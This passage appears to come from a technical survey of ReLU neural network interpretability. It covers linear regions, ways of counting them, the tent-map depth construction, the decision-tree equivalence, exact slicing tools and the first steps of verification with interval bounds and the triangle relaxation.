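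The researchers also checked how well each formula worked outside its own region, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the data formed two concentric circles, the formula for one of the largest regions had an AUC of 0.92 inside the region and 0.50 over all the training data. With the FICO data, many formulas did better over the full dataset than in their own regions, because their coefficients were similar. A reader can't tell from a single formula whether it works outside its region.

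Aletheia can merge neighbouring regions that have similar formulas and then fit a new formula to the data in each merged group. In repeated tests on the FICO data, this left between one and two formulas on average, and their AUC on new data was 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the networks. In a study of home loans, merging reduced 62 regions to three and slightly improved the predictions. A longer prediction period lowered the predicted risk of default for the weakest borrowers but raised it for the strongest.

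A bank could use the merged model, which is much easier to read. But its formulas describe the loan data and only approximate the original network, so they would not help someone who has to explain a decision the network has already made.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends unwrapping to convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, and to networks that process graphs. That paper and *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) both use the local formulas to calculate exact SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. When the formula is affine and the inputs are independent, an input's share is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* takes that average within one region, so its exact values still leave out the network's behaviour in other regions.

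Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, argue that a region's formula can also hide opposing influences. In their example, the inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 4. The path through one neuron contributes x2 − x1, which is 3, and the path through another contributes 4 − x1 − x2, which is −1. Adding these and the biases gives the complete formula, 5 − 2x1, in which x2 cancels out. Their method explains the output by the paths that support it most, in this case the first path alone.

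This recovers information that the complete formula loses, but it is a poor guide to what happens if an input changes. Raising x2 from 4 to 5 leaves the output at 3, as the complete formula predicts, whereas the first path alone suggests a rise of 1.

### Predicting a change that may cross a border

The inequalities show how far a "what if" prediction can go. At (0.6, 0.7) in the exclusive-or network, h2 has a total of 0.3, and x1 has a coefficient of 1 in that total. So x1 can fall by 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 before h2 switches off and the formula changes. In a larger network, someone would have to repeat this division for every neuron to find the nearest border in the direction of the change.

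For one region of the aircraft-sized network, the formulas for the five outputs contain 30 numbers, and the inequalities that define the region contain 1,800. The 30 numbers are enough to predict the effect of an input change small enough to stay in the region, but checking whether a particular change does may require the 1,800 as well.

Crossing a border changes the slope but doesn't make the output jump, because a ReLU's output rises gradually from zero. In the earlier example, the slope changes by 2 at the border. When x1 fell from 0.6 to 0.2, it went 0.1 past the border, so the old formula was wrong by only 0.2. A formula may therefore still be a good approximation just beyond its region.

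*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives some evidence of this from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's internal values as combinations of learned features. Li set one feature to zero and measured how the next layer's features changed. In a pair of autoencoders that used ReLUs, at least one later feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change. In five pairs that kept only the largest few features and set the others to zero, the features that switched accounted for 73% to 84%, because their values jumped when they switched. The ReLU result comes from only one pair, with a single layer of ReLUs after the change, and errors could build up more in a deep network.

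### Using the inequalities as explanations

In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use a region's inequalities to explain why a network chose one action over another. For a "why" explanation, their program lists the inequalities that define the input's region, adds the conditions under which the chosen action scores highest, and then removes every redundant condition.

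Suppose the exclusive-or network's answer is yes when its output is above 0.5. The point (0.6, 0.7) is in the region where x1 + x2 > 1, and a yes there also requires 2 − x1 − x2 > 0.5. The explanation is therefore that the sum of the inputs is between 1 and 1.5. This is accurate, but the lower limit is irrelevant to the answer. If the sum fell to 0.9, the output would be 0.9 and the answer would still be yes. The formula changes at 1, but the answer doesn't change until the sum falls to 0.5. Woods and colleagues call their explanations minimally complete, but that description applies only within one region.

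For a "why not" explanation, the program first checks whether the other action could win anywhere in the same region. If so, it compares the two actions' formulas. If not, it tries patterns that differ by one neuron, then by two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other action wins. It then reports the inequalities that differ. The search favours patterns with the fewest switched neurons, which may not require the smallest change to the input. In the worst case, it must try every possible pattern.

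Woods and colleagues accept that their explanations may not satisfy users. They name two main obstacles: the number of inputs and the network's lack of sparsity, meaning that few of its weights are zero. Each inequality can therefore involve every input, so one border in an image network can depend on a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Adding neurons can also lengthen the list of inequalities.

As an alternative, Woods and colleagues suggest describing a region by its corners, which give the highest and lowest value of each input. But a box with 20 inputs has more than a million corners. The ranges can also be uninformative. In the exclusive-or example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and their sum is between 1 and 1.5, each input can still be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Woods and colleagues have not tested either kind of explanation on users.

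### The three tasks with and without ReLUs

Removing the ReLUs would barely shorten an ordinary trace, but it would make "what if" questions much easier. Raising an input by 1 would always change the output by the same amount, so a person would need only one coefficient and would not have to know the current input. With ReLUs, they need the local coefficient, the distance to the nearest border and, if the change crosses that border, the formula on the other side. This may be partly why people in the worksheet experiment did worse with networks than with logistic regressions once an input changed, although the networks also required more arithmetic.

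Without ReLUs, it would also be easy to find the highest output when each input has an upper and lower limit. A person would set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient were positive and to its lower limit if it were negative. With ReLUs, the highest output could occur in any region, including one that contains no training data and is therefore missing from the lists that OpenBox and Aletheia produce.

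## How depth and width multiply the pieces

The effects of depth and width are easier to compare in a network with only one input, where the linear regions are intervals on a line, called pieces in this section. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a total, w·x + b, that changes sign at most once as x increases, so the neuron adds at most one border between pieces. A single hidden layer of n neurons therefore gives at most n + 1 pieces.

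A neuron in a later layer can switch on and off many times as x increases, because its total may rise and fall repeatedly.

### The tent map

The standard example is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1/2 the second ReLU is off, and T rises from 0 to 1. Between 1/2 and 1 both ReLUs are on, and T = 2 − 2x falls back to 0, so the two neurons make two linear pieces.

Suppose the output goes into a second copy of the same two neurons. The second copy traces one whole tent while the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, and another while that output falls back to 0, so the result has four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number, so ten copies have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. This takes only 20 ReLUs, in ten hidden layers of two. A single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 ReLUs to have as many pieces, and 1,024 to reproduce the function exactly,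 because one more ReLU has to set the slope at the start.

In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) used this construction to prove that some deep networks have no small shallow equivalent. His proof depends on the difference between widening a layer, which adds functions together, and adding a layer, which feeds one function into another. The sum of a function with k pieces and one with l pieces has at most k + l pieces, but feeding one into the other can give k × l.

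A shallow network can fail even to approximate a function that a deep network computes. Suppose 1,024 evenly spaced points have alternating labels of 0 and 1, and a network predicts 1 whenever its output is at least 1/2. Ten copies of the tent map, composed in sequence, label every point correctly. Telgarsky's bound implies that a network with a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs mislabels at least 20% of the points, whatever its weights.

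The deep version is also much easier to trace. It takes 40 multiplications, compared with 2,048 for a single layer of 1,024 neurons that computes the same function.

### The maximum for other shapes

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues had already described a more general version in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), comparing each layer to folding a sheet of paper. If a layer sends several intervals to the same outputs, whatever the later layers compute from those outputs is repeated in each interval. The tent map folds the line once, laying two intervals on top of each other, and a layer of n ReLUs can do this with n intervals.

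For d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least d, they prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, d)]

linear regions. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With one input, the bound is simply the product of all the widths, with 1 added to the last. Ten layers of two neurons can therefore give at least 2⁹ × 3 = 1,536 pieces. This is more than the tent map gives because the last layer doesn't have to fold anything and can use both its neurons to cut each folded interval into three.

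Along any straight line through the input space, each neuron adds at most one border to each existing piece, so a layer of n neurons cuts a piece into at most n + 1. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total number of pieces along the line is at most the product of (width + 1) over all the hidden layers.

The table applies both bounds to networks with one input and 300 hidden neurons:

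| Hidden layers | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most | Multiplications to trace one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 300 | 301 | 301 | 600 |
| 2 of 150 | 22,650 | 22,801 | 22,800 |
| 6 of 50 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 12,600 |
| 30 of 10 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 2,920 |

Depth raises the maximum number of pieces far more than width does. Doubling the width of the network with six layers of 50 units would multiply its maximum by about 64, while doubling its depth would roughly square it. The 30-layer network can have vastly more pieces than the two-layer one, but it is still much quicker to trace.

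### How many pieces networks usually have

These maximums depend on carefully chosen weights. A network of any shape has only one piece if all its weights are zero. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) study networks whose weights and biases are random, as they are before training. They prove that the average number of pieces in a fixed interval is roughly proportional to the number of neurons, however those neurons are divided into layers. The same is true along a line through the input space of a network with many inputs.

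A neuron creates a border wherever its total crosses zero. In a random network, the total rarely makes many full swings up and down, so it usually crosses zero only a few times. Each neuron therefore adds a few borders instead of cutting every existing piece. In the ten-layer tent network, by contrast, the total of one neuron in the last layer crosses zero 512 times.

The proof assumes that the weights and biases are independent and come from continuous distributions, that no bias is too likely to fall near any particular value, and that the neurons' totals don't, on average, change too steeply with the input. For standard random weights, Hanin and Rolnick guarantee a limit on this steepness, but the limit grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. That sum is 0.12 for six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 for ten layers of two. The result is therefore much weaker for very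 deep, narrow networks, which can fold with the fewest neurons.

Training changes the weights, so Hanin and Rolnick checked the result on networks they trained to recognise handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy. They counted the exact number of pieces along 100 lines through the input space in each of six runs. Before training, the number of pieces was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, never moving far from its starting value. A network with three layers of 64 neurons would therefore have around 192 pieces along a line, whereas the maximum is at least 266,240.

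They also measured the distance from random inputs to the nearest border, which limits how far a local formula is exact. The average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. Adding neurons therefore makes exact "what if" predictions harder, even though the number of pieces grows slowly.

### Why the folds are fragile

Hanin and Rolnick took a network similar to the tent construction and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, which removed most of its pieces. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of regions, so networks with weights close enough to those of their construction have at least as many regions. The two findings are compatible because noise of 0.1 is evidently too large a change.

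Halving the tent map's output weights stops depth from multiplying the pieces. The halved map, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2), peaks at 1/2 instead of 1, so a second copy never receives an input beyond its own fold and passes its input on unchanged. Ten copies still use 20 ReLUs in ten layers, but they have two pieces instead of 1,024. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses scaled tents like this one to argue that the advantage of depth disappears if efficiency means keeping the weights small rather than using few neurons.

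Training doesn't seem to find such folds easily. In *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks*, Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016) trained a network with one input and four hidden layers of 500 neurons on 1,000 points from a rapidly oscillating sawtooth wave. A network of that shape can have more than 60 billion pieces. But in both runs, the network got stuck before fitting the wave, and training beyond 20,000 passes through the data made no difference.

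They also trained networks of two, three and four hidden layers of 64 neurons to reproduce up to 2,500 random numbers. They measured how much each network could fit by adding up the squares of its outputs. A perfect fit would have scored about 2,500, but the highest scores were around 370, 580 and 600, so the fourth layer made almost no difference. In a separate network with 20 layers, 5% of the neurons in the third layer output zero for every training input and so added no pieces within the data. This share rose to 30% in the last layer.

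### Recent counts in small networks

Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal hidden layers to copy functions of one input with 4 to 32 pieces. By their upper limit, three layers with 2 neurons in total might be enough for 4 pieces, and 5 neurons for 16 pieces, but the smallest networks that succeeded had 108 and 144 neurons. No network of up to 192 neurons succeeded with 24 or 32 pieces. Success required an error of at most 0.02 everywhere, so some failed networks may have been close.

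They also counted regions in networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, which they trained on points with random labels. The networks began with about 1,150 regions. Training on 200 points raised the count to 2,436, and training on 500 points raised it to 4,229, but training on 10,000 points lowered it to 41. The networks with 41 regions had the shortest list of formulas but had failed to separate the two labels, so a low count can mean that a network has learned very little.

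These figures need some caution because the counts before training differed by only one or two regions across five runs, which would be surprising if each run had begun from different random weights. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (Qi and Wei, 2023) had earlier reported a very similar pattern, but it was written by two of the same researchers, so the two results are not independent. It also found that the number of pieces along a line stays near the number of neurons during training, as Hanin and Rolnick did.

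In *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025), increasing the depth of a network of width 128 from 2 to 4 raised the estimated number of regions from about 4,400 to 7,060, while the theoretical limit rose from 66 million to more than 4 × 10¹⁵. Longer training may reduce the number of regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier research in which the number fell suddenly late in training, just as the networks became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input.

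### Why counting pieces doesn't measure opacity

A function with many pieces can still be easy to follow. Applying the tent map ten times in a row produces about 500 times as many pieces as applying it once, but Telgarsky gives a formula for the result that amounts to one line: multiply x by 512, discard the whole-number part, and apply the tent map once to what is left. For x = 0.3, this gives 153.6, then 0.6, then 0.8.

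With this rule, a person can do all three tasks. Tracing takes a few seconds. To predict what happens if x rises to 0.301, they apply the rule again and get 0.224. They also know that the output for any x from 0 to 1 stays between 0 and 1, because the last step is always a single tent. Someone with a list of the 1,024 formulas would have the same information but would first have to find the right formula. The formula for 0.3 is 308 − 1,024x, which no longer applies at 0.301.

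When depth creates a very large number of pieces, they can't all be unrelated, even if a trained network lacks the tent map's regular pattern. A network with one input, one output and ten layers of two neurons has 61 weights and biases. Choosing 1,024 connected pieces freely between 0 and 1 would take 2,048 numbers to set the positions of the borders and the heights at the borders and ends. Montúfar and colleagues likewise describe functions built by folding as complicated but rigid, because the same computation repeats in many places. The pieces of a network with a single hidden layer can be much more varied, because every additional border needs its own neuron.

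In the tent network, a reader can see the pattern because every layer has the same weights. Rescaling each layer differently, as in the untidy version of the exclusive-or network, would hide the pattern without changing the function or its 1,024 pieces.

A network with few pieces can also be hard to follow. The apartment-price model had only one piece, but people who could see its eight weights still predicted its output badly. Conversely, the FICO credit network had thousands of regions, but Sudjianto and colleagues could merge most of them because their formulas hardly differed.

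The number of linear pieces matters to someone who has no shorter description of the network and must go through the pieces one by one. It then measures how many formulas they must read, but not how difficult each formula is or how much the formulas have in common.

### Are neural networks decision trees?

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) proves that any network with piecewise-linear activation functions has an exactly equivalent decision tree. It concludes that neural networks are interpretable by design and that thinking of them as black boxes is obsolete.

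The conversion turns each hidden neuron into a yes-or-no question about whether its total is positive. The algebra is the same as in unwrapping, so each question is about a weighted sum of the inputs, and a later neuron's question depends on the earlier answers. The last answer leads to a leaf, which contains the formula for that activation pattern.

For the exclusive-or network, the questions are whether x1 + x2 is above 0 and whether it is above 1. They lead to four leaves, including one for the pattern that no input produces. Removing it leaves one leaf for each of the three strips.

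A network with N hidden neurons gives a tree with N levels of questions and up to 2^N leaves. The aircraft-sized network would have up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Aytekin acknowledges that 64 neurons in the first layer alone would make the full tree intractable. Removing the leaves that no input can reach shrinks the tree by an amount that depends on the network. For the ten-layer tent network, it reduces about a million leaves to 1,024, which is still a lot for a function that can be written as a one-line rule.

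If someone could supply the right branch, following it would take less arithmetic than tracing the network. For the aircraft-sized network, it would take 1,525 multiplications (five for each of 300 questions, plus 25 for the outputs) instead of 13,000. Aytekin mentions computational savings as an advantage of the tree. But someone would first have to work out the coefficients for every question, and there are too many branches to do this in advance.

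The questions are also harder than those in an ordinary decision tree, which usually involve one input at a time. Researchers call a tree that tests weighted sums an oblique decision tree, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a similar equivalence for trees of this type. A converted network also lacks the shortcuts of the small trees in the worksheet experiment, because every branch includes a question for every hidden neuron before pruning.

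An equivalence between two models doesn't show which one is easier to read. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. The network's branches can share weights that a written-out tree has to repeat. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) extends network-to-tree conversion to curved activation functions by approximating them with straight pieces, but notes that this can greatly increase the number of regions.

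In a small example, Aytekin converts a network that has learned y = x² into a tree and prunes the tree from 16 leaves to 5. A reader can easily find the leaf for any x and calculate the output. But each leaf contains a straight-line formula, and the reader still has to notice that the five formulas together approximate x².

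## Why the number of inputs matters

Doubling the number of inputs adds less than 2% to the work of tracing the aircraft-sized network. The number of inputs matters much more to someone who wants to know how a network behaves on every combination of input values, because with one or two inputs they can look at a plot.

### Networks that fit on a plot

A network with one input and one output can be drawn as a curve on graph paper, whether it has two neurons or two million. Someone with the curve can read off the output for any input, see what happens if the input rises a little, and find the highest output over the plotted range, all without looking at the weights. With two inputs, they can do the same using a contour map.

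A plot can miss details, though, because plotting programs usually calculate the output only at evenly spaced points and join them up. Between inputs of 0 and 1, the output of the ten-layer tent network rises to 1 and falls back to 0 512 times. Its output is 0 at every multiple of 1/512, so a plot made from those 513 points would be a flat line. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) maps regions from a grid of sample points, so it can also miss regions that fall between them.

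*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced ExactLine, a method that computes a network's exact output at every point on a line through the input space. Plots made with it for an aircraft collision-avoidance network showed patches where the network advised a strong turn, surrounded by areas where it advised a weak one. With ordinary sampling, nobody knows how closely to space the points to be sure of catching such patches.

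According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), the five inputs of these aircraft networks are the distance to the other aircraft, its angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A map can show only two inputs, so whoever draws it has to fix the other three. Trying ten settings for each of those three would take 1,000 maps, which would still leave out everything between the settings. For a network whose input is a picture with 784 pixels, the same approach would take 10⁷⁸² maps.

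### Exact slices through larger networks

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that draws the exact regions on a plane through the input space. For an image network, the user might choose the plane that passes through three pictures. The first layer's borders are straight lines on this plane, and the program finds the polygons they enclose. It then works out the local formula in each polygon and uses it to draw the second layer's borders, which divide the polygon into smaller ones. It repeats this for each later layer.

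A bigger network takes longer to plot, but the plot isn't necessarily harder to read. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions on a slice through a network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 neurons. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions in VGG16, an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters.

The plots are most informative when the network has two inputs, because then the slice can cover all the inputs of interest. Humayun and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, six layers of 256 neurons, to calculate the distance from any point to an outline, using a different outline for each. The network with the more convoluted outline had many more regions. In a smaller network that reproduced a picture, all ten first-layer borders crossed the picture, but only four of the ten last-layer borders did. Each of the other six last-layer neurons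 therefore stayed either on or off across the whole picture, which would be hard to discover from the weights.

A slice through an image network leaves out much more. One fully connected network for recognising digits had 318 regions on its slice, and a convolutional network with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814. Every point on a plane through three pictures is a blend of those pictures, so the plot can't show what happens if one pixel changes. Humayun and colleagues found that region statistics varied little between randomly angled slices, so one slice may show how densely the regions are packed elsewhere, but it doesn't give their formulas. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to slices with more than two dimensions for future research.

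### Counting regions in one hidden layer

The flat border of a first-layer neuron is called a hyperplane, however many inputs there are. If n hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that a tiny shift would not change the number of regions, they cut a d-dimensional space into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions. It is easy to see why for lines on a plane. A new line crosses each of the n − 1 existing lines once, and these crossings divide it into n segments. Each segment cuts one region in two, so the nth line adds n regions. The first line makes two regions, the second makes four, the third makes seven, and the twentieth brings the total to 211. In three dimensions, the existing planes cut each new plane into as many pieces as the same number of lines would, so every additional input compounds the growth.

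| Inputs | Regions from 20 neurons | Regions from 300 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 301 |
| 2 | 211 | 45,151 |
| 5 | 21,700 | about 20 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 8 × 10³⁰ |

With 20 inputs, 20 neurons can form 2²⁰ regions, one for every possible on-off pattern, so more inputs can't add any. The exclusive-or network has three regions instead of the four given by the formula because its borders are parallel and so not in general position.

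### The typical count in deep networks

Deep networks can have far more regions than this, but random ones usually don't. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick consider a network with d inputs, N neurons, and random weights and biases. They prove that in any sufficiently large cube of the input space, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

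(T·N)^d / d! if N is at least d, and 2^N otherwise.

The depth doesn't appear in the formula. T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons' totals change with the input and how tightly the biases can cluster. The paper gives no general value for T. Because T is also raised to the power d, doubling it would multiply the limit for five inputs by 32. The theorem therefore limits how fast the number of regions grows as neurons are added, but doesn't predict the number.

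The exponent d comes from counting the corners of the regions. With d inputs, a corner inside the cube is a point where the borders of d neurons meet, and there are roughly N^d / d! ways to choose d neurons out of N. Each region within the cube has at least one corner, and at most 2^d regions can share a corner, so a limit on the number of corners also limits the number of regions.

Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that in a wide random network, a neuron in a later layer should add about as many regions as one in the first layer. The actual total over the whole input space should then be about N^d / d! for N neurons and d inputs, the same as for a single layer. For 300 neurons, that is 300 regions with one input, 45,000 with two and 20 billion with five. All three are tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, but someone reading one region's formula per second would need five minutes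 for the first network, twelve and a half hours for the second and about 640 years for the third.

*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proves a version of this estimate for networks with one input. As the layers become infinitely wide, the average number of pieces approaches the number of neurons at any depth, because each later neuron's total crosses zero once on average.

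Hanin and Rolnick also checked whether the pattern holds after training. They trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points. The networks started with close to the 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions estimated for 96 neurons. The number of regions rose by only a small factor as the networks memorised more points, and the rise disappeared when the task became too hard to learn.

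In digit-recognition networks, the number of regions on a plane through the origin and two training images began near N² / 2, where N is the number of neurons, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. These counts test the formula only in two dimensions, although the networks had 784 inputs. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's limit is 2^N, which holds for any network. Activation patterns are therefore "surprisingly few" only if the network has many more neurons than inputs.

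*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives exact figures for the aircraft networks. Its method needed between 114,155 and 679,523 separate sets to describe the outputs of each of twelve networks over one box of inputs, and it failed to finish another network within 48 hours. These figures are far below 20 billion, but they cover only part of the input space.

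### How many borders surround a region

Someone who wants to predict the effect of a small change needs to know only the borders of the current region. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that regions have on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. The proof applies to all fully connected ReLU networks except those with certain special weights, such as weights that make borders exactly parallel.

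Each neighbour lies across one side of the region, so a region of the aircraft-sized network has at most ten sides on average. About 290 of the 300 inequalities that describe the region are therefore redundant, but someone still has to work out which ones. The regions in SplineCam's two-dimensional slices had four corners on average, which is consistent with the limit of 2d = 4.

Regions have more neighbours in networks with more inputs. Gaines and Bi also prove that every region has at least as many neighbours as there are inputs or first-layer neurons, whichever is smaller. In a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 first-layer neurons, every region therefore has at least 784 neighbours. In their experiments, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than regions that didn't, so the average may understate how many a user would encounter.

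### Narrow layers and the inputs that remain

A network can receive many inputs but pass on only a few numbers. If its first hidden layer has one neuron, everything afterwards depends on one weighted sum, and all the borders between linear regions are parallel. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, call this the bottleneck effect. In a region where only k neurons in a layer are on, the next layer's n borders can create at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k) parts. Later layers can't recover the lost dimensions, so a narrow layer limits the number of regions more when it comes early.

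If a network has at least 22 inputs and two hidden layers, the first with 2 neurons and the second with 20, one upper limit on its number of regions is 254. Swapping the two layers raises that limit to 4,194,281.

Serra and colleagues trained ten digit-recognition networks for each way of dividing 22 neurons between two layers and counted their regions exactly. The counts were lopsided in the same way as the limits. Serra and Ramalingam (2018) calculated a tighter limit for the same networks in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* by accounting for neurons that can't switch in some or all regions and so don't divide those regions. This closed 73% of the gap between the earlier limit and the true count when the first layer had only one neuron, but only about 1% or less when both layers had at least seven.

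The bottleneck can even reverse the advantage of depth. With one input, two layers of 10 neurons can have up to 121 pieces, whereas one layer of 20 can have at most 21. With 20 or more inputs, one layer of 20 can have all 1,048,576 possible pieces, but the two-layer network can have at most 616,666. Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer always has a higher maximum than a deeper network with the same number of neurons. The small networks that classify clothing images in the OpenBox experiments meet this condition, with 784 inputs and ten hidden neurons.

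A narrow first layer can also help a reader. If a network has 784 inputs but only two first-layer neurons, a map with those neurons' outputs as its axes can show what the rest of the network computes. The reader still has to make sense of two weighted sums of 784 pixels, and people struggled with eight weights in the apartment-price experiment.

### Olah's argument for reading the weights

The volume of a network's input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody has time to examine the network's behaviour throughout it. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argues that every attempt to understand a network has to overcome this growth. He describes studying small networks with few inputs as a way of "dodging the problem". Studying only the region around one input is another partial answer.

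Olah's own answer comes from reverse engineering, in which programmers work out what a compiled program does from its machine code. A program can also have a vast number of inputs, but programmers don't need to try them all because the code is a much shorter description of its behaviour. A network's weights and biases are likewise a finite description of its behaviour. The aircraft-sized network has 13,305 weights and biases, whereas a list of formulas for 20 billion regions would contain 600 billion numbers.

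The number of inputs isn't enough on its own to make a function hard to learn from examples. If someone knows that a network is a weighted sum of 784 inputs plus a constant, they can work out the whole formula from 785 traces. But the traces can't tell them that the network really is a weighted sum. Consider a network whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1 and whose output is

y = x1 + 1,000·ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x784 − 783.5).

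For almost every picture, y equals x1. The ReLU switches on only when the picture is almost completely white, and a fully white picture gives an output of 501. Someone could test random pictures for a lifetime without finding this, but would see it immediately by reading the weights.

The example supports Olah's claim that the weights are the right place to look. It doesn't show that people can understand typical weights, because the ones in this example are unusually tidy. Rescaling the weights made even the exclusive-or network hard to recognise. Olah accepts that understanding a network may be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program. He argues that readers must first divide the neurons' values into parts that make sense separately, as programmers divide a computer's memory into variables, but acknowledges that many neurons don't divide up so neatly.

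### Do real data occupy only a few dimensions?

One reply to Olah is that nobody needs to understand a network on every possible input. Most combinations of 784 pixels look like static, and real pictures may occupy a much smaller set with far fewer dimensions. Olah says he was once quite invested in this idea, but he now thinks the set of real pictures must still have a great many dimensions because, for example, any object could enter a photograph from any side. The example is plausible, but he doesn't measure the number of dimensions.

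The reply would work well if the data lay on a flat plane, because a person could rewrite the first layer in terms of two coordinates on the plane and plot the network exactly. But the number of dimensions would have to be very small. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, a network with 300 neurons would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ regions even if the data filled only ten dimensions.

A finite dataset can't occupy more regions than it has examples, and it may occupy far fewer. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) found that, after training, the data could occupy far fewer activation patterns than the network had neurons. For random networks, Hanin and Rolnick's result gives roughly as many regions along a line as there are neurons. The OpenBox network that put more than 98% of its training pictures in one region is a similar case. In the FICO credit network,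 however, most records were alone in their regions.

Regions also seem to be denser near the data. Humayun and colleagues found this around real images, including images the network had not seen in training. A reader who considers only realistic inputs may therefore avoid most of the input space but still have to deal with the part where regions are densest.

This restriction may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how a clothing classifier handles ordinary pictures. But a collision-avoidance network also has to give safe advice in encounters that no one has recorded.

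## How verification programs check every input

Nobody can test a collision-avoidance network on every possible encounter, because there are infinitely many, so verification programs, or verifiers, work from the network's weights. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and the verifier tries to determine whether every input in the set gives an allowed output. It may prove that they all do, find a counterexample (an input whose output is not allowed), or run out of time.

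*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) calls a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer.

### Bounding the exclusive-or network

A verifier might have to prove that the exclusive-or network's output y is at most 1.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. We know this is true from the three strips, because y never exceeds 1. But listing every region is impractical for larger networks, so verifiers need another method.

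The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. Writing s for x1 + x2, the steps are:

- s is between 0 and 2, so h1 is too.
- The total for h2 is s − 1, which is between −1 and 1, so h2 is between 0 and 1.
- y = h1 − 2·h2 is therefore between 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

An upper bound of 2 doesn't prove the claim. It is too high because it combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, and no input produces both.

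The intervals still show that the total for h1 is never negative here, so its ReLU does nothing and h1 equals s. Only h2's ReLU is unstable, meaning the bounds don't show it to be always on or always off. If no ReLU were unstable, the network would follow a single formula over the whole square.

The triangle relaxation replaces an unstable ReLU with three linear constraints. For h2 they are

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ s − 1 and h2 ≤ s/2.

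The third constraint is that the ReLU's output h lies on or below the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If the total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, this means h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Together the three constraints enclose a triangle that contains the graph.

Since h1 = s, the output y is s − 2·h2, which is highest when h2 is as small as possible. Up to s = 1, the smallest allowed h2 is 0, so y is s. Above s = 1, the smallest allowed h2 is s − 1, so y is 2 − s. The upper bound is therefore 1. The output is lowest when h2 is at its largest allowed value, s/2, which gives a lower bound of 0. These bounds prove the claim, and in this case they are also exact.

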